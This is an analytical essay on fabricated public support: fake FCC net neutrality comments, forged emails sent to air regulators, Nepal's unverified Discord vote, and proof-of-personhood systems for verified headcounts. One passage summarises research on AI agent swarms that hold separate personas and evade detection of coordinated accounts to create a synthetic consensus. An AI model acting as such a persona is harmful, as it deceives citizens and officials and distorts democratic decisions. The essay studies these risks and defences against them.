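An inspector who doubted the Afghan payroll could visit a post and count the soldiers, but supporters who exist only as names or accounts on a website are harder to find. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules and did not check who had sent them. In Nepal in 2025, 7,713 votes on Discord, an online chat service, helped choose a prime minister. In both cases officials acted before anyone had established who the supporters were.

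### Eighteen million fakes

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra for it. The FCC adopted rules to enforce it under President Barack Obama, and the broadband industry sued to stop them and lost (Arbel, 2021). In 2017 the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal the rules. American agencies have to consider public comments on such proposals, and this one drew more than any earlier proceeding.

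Reporters noticed the fakes almost immediately, but a trustworthy count took four more years. On May 10, before the Commission had voted to begin the repeal, *FCC Buried By Fake and Hate-Filled Comments on Net Neutrality* (Pressman, 2017) described thousands of identical comments and said that reporters from The Verge were contacting the supposed authors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 10, 2017 | News reports describe fake comments |
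| May 18, 2017 | The FCC votes to begin the repeal; the docket holds 2.2 million comments by the next morning |
| August 30, 2017 | The comment period closes with about 21.9 million |
| December 14, 2017 | The FCC votes for the repeal |
| December 3, 2018 | Pai acknowledges millions of fraudulent comments |
| May 6, 2021 | New York's attorney general publishes her findings |

The attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) attributes 8.5 million of them to a campaign funded by the broadband industry, 7.7 million to one 19-year-old student, and 1.6 million to an unknown source.

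Broadband for America, an industry-funded group, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment, on a campaign that was supposed to recruit real people. According to Law & Crime, most of the recruits were to come from marketing websites. People signing up for a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product would see an invitation to join the campaign next to the offer. The companies hired to recruit them faked people's consent instead, and one comment carried the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

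One small advertising firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* explains that investigators traced about 1.4 million of the names to hacked records dumped online in 2016. The firm had copied most of the others from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

These names and addresses belonged to real people, so nobody could have recognised the fraud just by reading the comments. According to the Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General*, the attorney general's office had to obtain tens of thousands of internal emails, as well as invoices, bank records and hundreds of millions of data records. That took legal powers that reporters and researchers don't have.

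The student's comments, which supported net neutrality, were much cruder. They probably make up most of the 7.57 million copies of a single sentence that the FCC pointed out in a fact sheet before the vote. Nearly all of the copies came from 45,001 supposed individuals with email addresses from a fake-account generator, each of whom had sent the sentence more than 90 times.

Each side had a reason to look for the other's fakes, and supporters of net neutrality did so by emailing commenters to ask whether they had written to the FCC. On the day of the vote, Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017) reported that such checks had found nearly all the support for repeal to be fake and nearly all the support for the existing rules to be real. Net neutrality supporters were right to suspect the industry's comments, but few of the people who had supposedly backed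 repeal replied, and those who didn't may have been invented or may have ignored the email. Counting only people who reply also misses invented supporters of the existing rules, such as the student's. The checks gave the Commission good reason to investigate but not a reliable total.

### Whether the number mattered

In July 2017 Pai said that "the raw number is not as important as the substantive comments", as the Benton Institute's *Do Your FCC Comments Matter?* reports. In letters dated January 11, 2018, he told senators who had asked him to delay the vote that the FCC did not decide policy by tallying comments and had never spent the "massive amount of resources" needed to verify identities (FCC, 2018). It had not relied on comments that merely stated a preference. When people complained that somebody had used their name, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so.

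This is a reasonable way to treat arguments, since a legal point is equally good whoever sends it. The federal government similarly advises users of its comment website that "the comment process is not a vote", as an essay in The Regulatory Review notes.

There is no proof that the fake comments decided the outcome, and there are reasons to doubt it. Pai had proposed the repeal before most of the comments arrived. The two largest sources of fakes also supported opposite sides, one with 8.5 million comments and the other with 7.7 million, so they distorted the total far more than the balance. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, who voted against repeal, objected to a "corrupt process" in her dissent (Rosenworcel (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting*), and that objection holds even if the result would have been the same without the fakes.

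According to the attorney general's report, the campaign's funders believed that public support would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that they wanted Pai to be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. Even if a large count changes no commissioner's mind, it can make the decision easier to defend to Congress and the press, though nobody has measured whether this one did.

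The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, although she found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. In 2021 three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and in 2023 three more agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The settlements did not reopen the repeal. A regulator can reverse such a decision only by going through the whole process again, and the FCC later began another net neutrality proceeding.

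Other agencies had the same problem as the FCC. A Senate subcommittee, whose findings Claremont McKenna College reproduces, concluded that agencies could not tell whether people were commenting under valid identities. Only one of the agencies it contacted had referred suspicious comments to the FBI.

### Twenty thousand emails in California

Shortly after the New York findings, Henry Farrell and Bruce Schneier wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the 2017 fakes because the comments were relatively crude. They warned that AI could produce large numbers of comments that seemed genuine. Several recent campaigns have used software that advertises AI features, but it is much less clear whether AI wrote the comments.

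The best documented of these campaigns concerned the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage people to buy electric ones. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

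The district's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent the emails or authorised someone else to do so. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). The district decided that five replies were too few to support a conclusion.

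That was statistically correct. Even if the five were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being unauthorised. By the margin-of-error formula for quick counts, a margin of five percentage points requires (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.05)² replies, or about 384. If one person in ten answers, staff would have to contact roughly 3,800 people, which would take a few people with telephones perhaps a week. More replies would not remove the bias from people who never answer, although staff could call them again or look for them in public records.

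CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three people might have forgotten sending the emails. He said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them would have had to agree. He also denied that AI had written the letters, though he said other campaigns were using the tool. Citing confidentiality agreements, he would not explain how the company had produced the comments. It is therefore confirmed that mass comments were sent through an AI-branded platform and that some of their supposed authors disowned them, but it is not confirmed that AI wrote them.

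Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. One board member who voted against the rules cited their cost to households. As with the FCC, nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the emails.

Similar reports have come from other places. Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents said that emails sent to the regional air regulator in their names were forged, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The campaign used another platform that advertises AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group behind the campaign claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying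 the rules. In North Carolina, some people denied sending CiviClick emails in support of a gas pipeline. Officials in Ohio have received seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy (SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026)).

### A check before the decision

New Mexico has shown that officials can examine a whole docket while the decision is still open. Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, needs an air quality permit from the state's environment department. On June 30, 2026, a local news site reported that comments supporting the project had used residents' names without their permission. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation in July, and the department changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

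Torrez published his first findings on October 14. His office had analysed all 17,419 comments, including the internet addresses they came from, as described by Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter supporting the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, and most gave phone numbers from outside the state.
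- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- Twenty-two comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations came from one computer. Several of the officials said they had not written or authorised them.

These patterns do not prove that the commenters were invented. An advocacy website that forwards its members' comments could send thousands of genuine ones from a single address. Torrez did not say who was responsible or what they intended, and he did not allege that AI was used. He concluded that the comments could not be used to measure public opinion until they were verified. He asked the department to set the suspicious ones aside and to consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them.

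The findings came 106 days after the first news report, and the FCC had the same number of days between the end of its comment period and its vote. The FCC could perhaps have done a similar analysis in that time, although it had more than a thousand times as many comments, and New Mexico's analysis still did not establish how many people really supported the project. The more useful difference is that New Mexico had not yet decided on the permit. A regulator can usually postpone a decision while it checks the numbers, much as a bank could close its doors for an examination.

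### Nepal's three days without a prime minister

Nepal's leaders had much less time. In September 2025 young people protested against corruption and a ban on social media, and the police response on September 8 was deadly. By the next day the protesters' anger had spread far beyond the ban. The government's main administrative building was on fire, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned that day. The army imposed a curfew. By September 12 the president had appointed Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice, as interim prime minister, according to OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025).

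In between, protesters discussed the succession on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The main server, or group of chat rooms, was Youth Against Corruption, run by Hami Nepal, an organisation known for disaster relief. Reports of the server's membership range from more than 100,000 to more than 160,000. More than 10,000 people, including many Nepalis abroad, joined one debate, and about 6,000 others watched on YouTube, according to Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’*. During the debate, participants questioned protest leaders and tried to contact possible candidates.

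Members voted in several polls. The final round on September 10 drew 7,713 votes, according to The Daily Star's *Gen Z chose Nepal’s new PM in Discord ahead of official announcement*. About one in twenty members voted, if the server had 145,000 members as The Independent reports. According to Crypto News Navigator, a news aggregator relying on a South China Morning Post report, the moderators closed the poll after Karki had apparently passed 50%, and some participants thought the vote was flawed.

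No known record shows that anyone checked who the voters were, whether they lived in Nepal, or whether anyone had voted from several accounts. A person can open more than one Discord account. If Karki won about half of the 7,713 votes, her entire total could have come from fewer than 4,000 accounts. For comparison, one student in the United States had submitted 7.7 million net neutrality comments eight years earlier.

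No evidence has emerged that anybody faked votes for Karki, and she could plausibly have won without them. She was known for integrity and opposing corruption, and she had become the favourite over several polls. But nobody could have ruled out fabrication in the two days between the final vote and her swearing-in. The air district in California at least had names and email addresses to check. An investigator with a list of Discord usernames would not have known whom to call, and any system for showing that each account belonged to a different person would have had to exist before the crisis.

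Even if an identity check had confirmed that every vote came from a different Nepali, the voters would still have been a self-selected group in a country of about 30 million people. They had internet access, had heard about the server and were free to take part that day. Their votes could show that Karki had real support among the protesters, but not that most of the country wanted her.

### What the army and the president used the vote for

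The Discord vote had no legal force, so Karki needed the support of people who could put her in office. According to the aggregator's account, army chiefs met the server's organisers and asked them to propose an interim prime minister. Protest leaders then proposed Karki to the army. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* reports that the military leaders and the president accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis.

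Observers disagree about how much the voters decided. Gupta writes in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost* that protesters and citizens selected Karki through the digital vote. Someone interviewed by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM thought that Hami Nepal had used the server to "legitimise their choice". BOOM's article also describes the discussions as biased, because Hami Nepal's members had been promoting Balendra Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu, until he stepped aside. Their support for Shah suggests that Karki was not the person the organisers had wanted from the start.

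Both accounts could be partly right. The army needed a name that the protesters would accept, but the protests had no central organisation and so no obvious leader to negotiate with. A public vote solved this problem even if it measured opinion badly. Local media broadcast the votes, so protesters who preferred someone else could see that many others had settled on Karki, and the generals could see that the protesters knew it. But the generals, unlike Chile's junta in 1988, had no independent count of real ballots.

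This is also why a later finding of fraud might have changed little. Once the army, the president and the protest leaders had all accepted Karki, she had their support whether or not the votes were real. Withdrawing it would have reopened the question of who governed, days after the government's headquarters had burned.

The appointment was temporary, though. According to Gizbot, the protesters wanted an interim leader to oversee new elections. If somebody had faked the Discord result, the whole country could still have voted for a different government, but the leader installed by fake votes would have overseen that election.

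## Proof of personhood and the time a verified headcount takes

The participants who debated Nepal's next prime minister on Discord were probably real people, though nobody checked. In a similar debate today, some could be AI personas that remember earlier conversations, answer objections and support each other. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could run thousands of these personas and produce a synthetic consensus, in which the apparent supporters are AI.

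A proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one real person who holds no other account in the same system. Requiring one from each supporter would expose a crowd inflated by fake or duplicate accounts. Existing methods are slow when a person first joins and quick afterwards, so how long a headcount takes during a crisis depends largely on how many people joined before it.

### What researchers know about AI swarms

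Platforms usually find networks of fake accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, such as identical posts or matching schedules. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of AI agents that could avoid this kind of detection. The agents keep separate identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight. They could join many communities at once and make an idea seem to have support from people who normally disagree. Community Notes looks for the same kind of agreement before it publishes a correction.

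Some of the means of creating a false majority already exist. Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. But Schroeder and colleagues give no example of a swarm that has created a false majority, and they describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims".

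The best-measured operation that Schroeder and colleagues cite is a reason to be cautious about the forecast. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran the campaign, so it faced limits of cost and speed that AI can help overcome. That is plausible, but cheaper posts make little difference if they reach the same small audience, and nobody has yet shown that a swarm can reach a much larger one.

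### Where each design loses time

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) divides proof of personhood into enrolment and use. During enrolment, an issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives them a digital credential. To use it, the person proves to a website or vote counter that they hold a valid credential, which can take seconds. Enrolment is slower because the check has to rely on something AI cannot do, such as turning up in person.

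World, which launched in 2023 as Worldcoin, enrols people by scanning their eyes with a device called an Orb. The Orb turns the pattern of the iris into a code, and the system compares the code with those of people already enrolled. Everyone has to travel to an Orb and wait their turn, so the speed of enrolment depends on how many Orbs there are.

Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* reports that World had more than 39 million users in July 2026, of whom just over 18 million had scanned their eyes. At the end of May, the website of Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, listed 18,038,855 unique people, about one in 450 worldwide, and World ID users in 191 countries. Coverage is uneven, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) cites roughly 1.1 million users in North America.

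World has also been growing slowly. Its total in mid-April was about 17.9 million, which implies that only about 23,000 people a week joined over the next six weeks, though this estimate is rough because the April figure is rounded. In June, Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reported that the company had announced layoffs and planned to shrink in most of its markets. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, had objected to the eye scans.

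Idena, a blockchain project that began operating in 2019, collects no biometric data. It describes its method as giving everyone in the world the same kind of test at the same time. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) explains that participants have two minutes to solve six puzzles, each by picking the arrangement of pictures that tells a sensible story. Very few people are quick enough to pass for two accounts in that time.

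Because everyone takes the test at the same time, ten million people could in principle finish as quickly as ten thousand. But an account needs four sessions for full status, and sessions take place every one to three weeks, so the process takes three to nine weeks from the first session. New members also need an invitation. The network peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022.

Bots did not get past Idena's puzzles during the study, which ended in May 2022. AI has become much better at interpreting images since then, so the puzzles may no longer keep bots out. They may also exclude real people. A contributor to the forum thread *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?* found the puzzles very hard and thought solving them required certain cultural assumptions.

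Pseudonym parties, an idea from the computer scientist Bryan Ford, apply the same principle without puzzles. People gather in many places at the same hour, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one token on the way out. An AI system cannot attend. But ten million people would need 20,000 venues holding 500 each, and organising that would be about as much work as a national election.

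Other systems rely on existing members to vouch for new ones, or on other human judgments. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews these approaches. A vouching network can grow only as fast as its members find people they are willing to vouch for.

Adler and colleagues suggest that trusted bodies could issue credentials based on checks they have already made. For example, a government could offer one to everybody with a tax number. A passport is evidence that its holder once went through an in-person check, so the holder might enrol from home in minutes. Building the system and persuading websites and users to adopt it would take most of the time. The proposal is a set of requirements that many systems could meet, so it has no members of its own.

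Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single body controls who can take part online. A person could then hold a credential from each issuer and be counted more than once. If a poll accepted credentials from five issuers, 10,000 votes could come from as few as 2,000 people. Whoever runs the poll can avoid this by accepting only one issuer, but that issuer would then decide who can be counted.

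A state has a head start because it already keeps registers of its citizens. European Union law requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, which lets people prove facts about themselves from a phone, by the end of 2026. Use is voluntary, but once most adults have a wallet, a government could organise a verified vote quickly. However, Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They also warn that a hostile government could silence dissenters by denying them credentials.

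### Ten million people in 28 days

Suppose that a false crowd appears in a country where nobody has enrolled, and the authorities decide to check ten million people. The time this takes is

days = people / (stations × people per hour × hours per day)

If 1,000 stations each enrol 30 people an hour for 12 hours a day, they enrol 360,000 people a day and reach ten million in about 28 days. This assumes that the stations already exist and that a new person steps forward at each one every two minutes all day.

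Actual enrolment has been much slower. World reached ten million verified people in January 2025, about a year and a half after its launch, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Tools for Humanity's job advertisement *Software Engineer Full Stack* claims more than 350,000 verifications a week. This weekly figure is slightly less than the stations in the example handle in a day, and far more than the recent growth in World's total suggests.

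In the growth model from the first section, a movement that doubles daily and is helped by fake supporters reaches a quarter of the population in two days. Enrolling ten million people in one day would take about 28,000 stations, nearly as many as the 30,026 polling stations in Venezuela's 2024 election. Countries can run that many stations for a day, but only after months of preparation and with an existing list of voters.

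Pre-enrolment, registering and checking people before a crisis, removes the 28 days from the verification delay. The register then has to be kept up to date, because people die, emigrate and lose their phones. Adler and colleagues call for credentials to expire, or for issuers to recheck holders regularly, which also limits the use of stolen credentials. If a credential lasts a year, ten million people need about 27,400 renewals a day, which 76 of the stations in the example could handle. If it lasts a month, the country needs more than 900 stations, almost as many as for the emergency enrolment. Longer intervals between checks need fewer stations but let errors build up, as they did in Afghanistan's biometric payroll.

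### Asking people who have already enrolled

Once people have enrolled, nearly all the remaining time goes into letting them vote, because a computer can add up ten million votes almost at once. If voting stays open for 12 hours and everyone believes the result, the movement in the growth model reaches a quarter of the population after 3.2 days instead of 2.0. That delay would be useful in a political movement that doubles daily, but 12 hours would be too long in a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, where early withdrawals doubled at least every five and a half hours. Noticing the false claim and calling a vote would take additional time.

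The counter could instead poll a random sample of enrolled people. About 9,600 replies would give a margin of error of one percentage point, as in a quick count, and sampling individuals avoids the problem of neighbours who vote alike. A sample is also small enough for staff to pursue the people who have not answered, although it does not make any one person answer sooner. If each call takes ten minutes, 500 callers can try 10,000 people in under three and a half hours, but would need about 140 days of continuous calling to try ten million.

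These calls require a list of telephone numbers, which conflicts with the privacy that Adler and colleagues want. In their design, the issuer keeps as little identifying information as possible and cannot see where anyone uses a credential. A counter could still draw a sample by publishing a random number after enrolment closes and having each person's device use it to check whether its owner is in the sample. If each credential had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, about 10,000 of the ten million people would be chosen, so the counter would know roughly how many had failed to answer, but staff could not telephone those people.

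People who don't answer may be busy, frightened, opposed or indifferent, and whoever is counting can't tell which. Without making assumptions about them, the person counting can only place support somewhere between the number of people who said they support the movement and that number plus everyone who didn't answer.

| Share who answer | Support among those who answer | Possible support among everyone asked |
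|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 24% to 94% |
| 60% | 55% | 33% to 73% |
| 80% | 65% | 52% to 72% |
| 95% | 55% | 52% to 57% |

The first two rows do not show which side has the majority. The Carter Center used similar reasoning about the missing forms in Venezuela. In a close contest, the counter needs either answers from nearly everyone or good reason to think that the people who did not answer resemble those who did.

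### Renting a verified person

Someone who cannot register fake people can pay real people to enrol. In Singapore in 2024, migrant workers created World accounts and handed control of them to agents for about $45 each, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). If those were Singapore dollars, the price was about US$34. The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency* describes an agent directing the workers, who made up most of the queue at one shopping mall on the six days reporters visited.

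There are similar reports from elsewhere, but with weaker evidence that the buyers wanted the accounts themselves. Sherwood News' *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that paid refugees, homeless people and people with addictions to enrol and hand over the cryptocurrency they received for joining. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* reports that sellers offered iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30 in 2023, but it was unclear whether the scans were genuine. Worldcoin denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

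The most detailed evidence comes from Idena, where Ohlhaver and colleagues found that real people were passing the tests for operators who controlled their accounts. In each of the 31 largest pools, the accounts transacted together or in quick succession and sent their earnings to the operator. Twenty-three groups controlled at least 40% of the network, or about 6,000 accounts, by May 2022. Passing the test took about half an hour and earned $2 to $14. A video from one Egyptian operator showed that the pool's members included children. One of the study's authors founded Idena and another holds its currency. Their unflattering result is easier to believe because they had a reason to play the problem down.

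Idena guarded against account sales by locking a fifth of each account's rewards. Withdrawing the locked money destroyed the account, so a seller could take the buyer's payment, then withdraw the money and leave the buyer with nothing. This discouraged one-off sales, but operators got around it by paying people to come back for every test. Regular rechecks, which Adler and colleagues also recommend, therefore make renting people more expensive but don't prevent it.

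Limiting the votes of pools worked better. From March 2021, operators could openly combine accounts to save on running costs, but each pool had only one vote. By May 2022, large pools held about 61% of the accounts but only about 2.4% of the votes. Operators accepted this because they wanted the rewards more than the votes. In a political headcount, the votes would be the valuable part, so operators would have a strong reason to hide their pools.

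Renting real people is still far more expensive than inventing fake ones. Suppose that three million people vote honestly and 45% of them support a movement. Giving it a majority would take more than 300,000 rented votes, which would cost about $10 million at the Singapore price. The same number of fake net neutrality comments would have cost the broadband industry's campaign about $150,000. Hundreds of thousands of people queueing to enrol would also attract attention, just as far smaller numbers did in Singapore.

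But if operators have already gathered accounts to make money, a political buyer could hire them within hours, so pre-enrolment would speed up the fraud as well as the count. Rented accounts also have more influence when few other people answer. If operators control 5% of the enrolled accounts and answer with all of them, while 30% of the other account holders answer, the operators supply about 15% of the replies.

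People may also give up control under pressure, as when an employer or a commander demands to see a vote on someone's phone. A system can let people vote again before the deadline and count only their last choice, which protects anyone who can later vote in private. Revoting does not help a person whose operator holds the account's secret key, and Ohlhaver and colleagues found that some Idena participants did not know what their key was for.

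### Real people without sincere support

Even if nobody rents credentials or coerces their holders, a credential shows only that a supporter is a unique person. If an AI swarm has already persuaded a million real people to join a movement, an accurate headcount will include all of them. It can show that the swarm's personas are fake, but not how many people would have joined without them. A late count could therefore make the movement look more legitimate, because it would confirm that most of its supporters are now real.

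A verified person may also have given the question no thought. In March 2026 World introduced a tool that lets AI agents act for verified people, and Adler and colleagues see this kind of delegation as a good use for credentials. If a site knows that a real person is responsible for each agent, it can block people who misuse their agents. In a vote, however, an agent might choose for someone who has never heard of the movement.

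People who enrol may differ from those who do not. If 10 million of a country's 30 million people have enrolled and 60% of them support a movement, support in the whole country could be anywhere from 20% to 87%, even if everyone enrolled votes honestly. Pollsters normally reduce this problem by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they cannot tell which group someone belongs to from a credential that reveals nothing about its holder. Adler and colleagues note that people could combine it with other credentials, such as proof of where they live. Each added detail improves the estimate but makes the holder easier to identify.

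### Names or secrecy

If a movement publishes its supporters' names, anyone, including the police, can look for duplicates and telephone some of the people listed. Schroeder and colleagues warn that requiring real identities could deter bots but endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they suggest letting verified people post anonymously instead. A public list would also miss supporters who falsify their preferences out of fear.

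Adler and colleagues offer a way to count people without collecting their names. A credential creates a different pseudonym for each service, so a vote counter can reject a second vote from the same credential without learning who holds it. Neither the issuer nor other services can connect the vote to anything else the person does. Published totals can still reveal how people in small groups voted. If a battalion learns that all 12 members of one unit support a revolt, everyone knows how each member voted.

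Secrecy also makes the register harder to audit. Cryptography can show that every vote came from a valid credential, but not that the issuer gave each credential to a real person. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who didn't exist, much as Afghan officials kept ghost soldiers on the payroll. Inspectors could ask a random sample of holders to appear in person. If one credential in 20 were fake, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. No one would appear for a fake credential, but some real people would also stay away because they were ill or afraid to show their faces. Inspectors would need time to distinguish these absences from fakes, so they would have to audit the register before a crisis.

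Some people will reject a count because of who runs it. Altman co-founded World and also runs OpenAI, so people who suspect an AI company of faking a crowd may not believe World when it says the crowd is real. A result would be more credible if two organisations with opposing interests counted separately and agreed, but each would need its own register of enrolled people before the crisis began.
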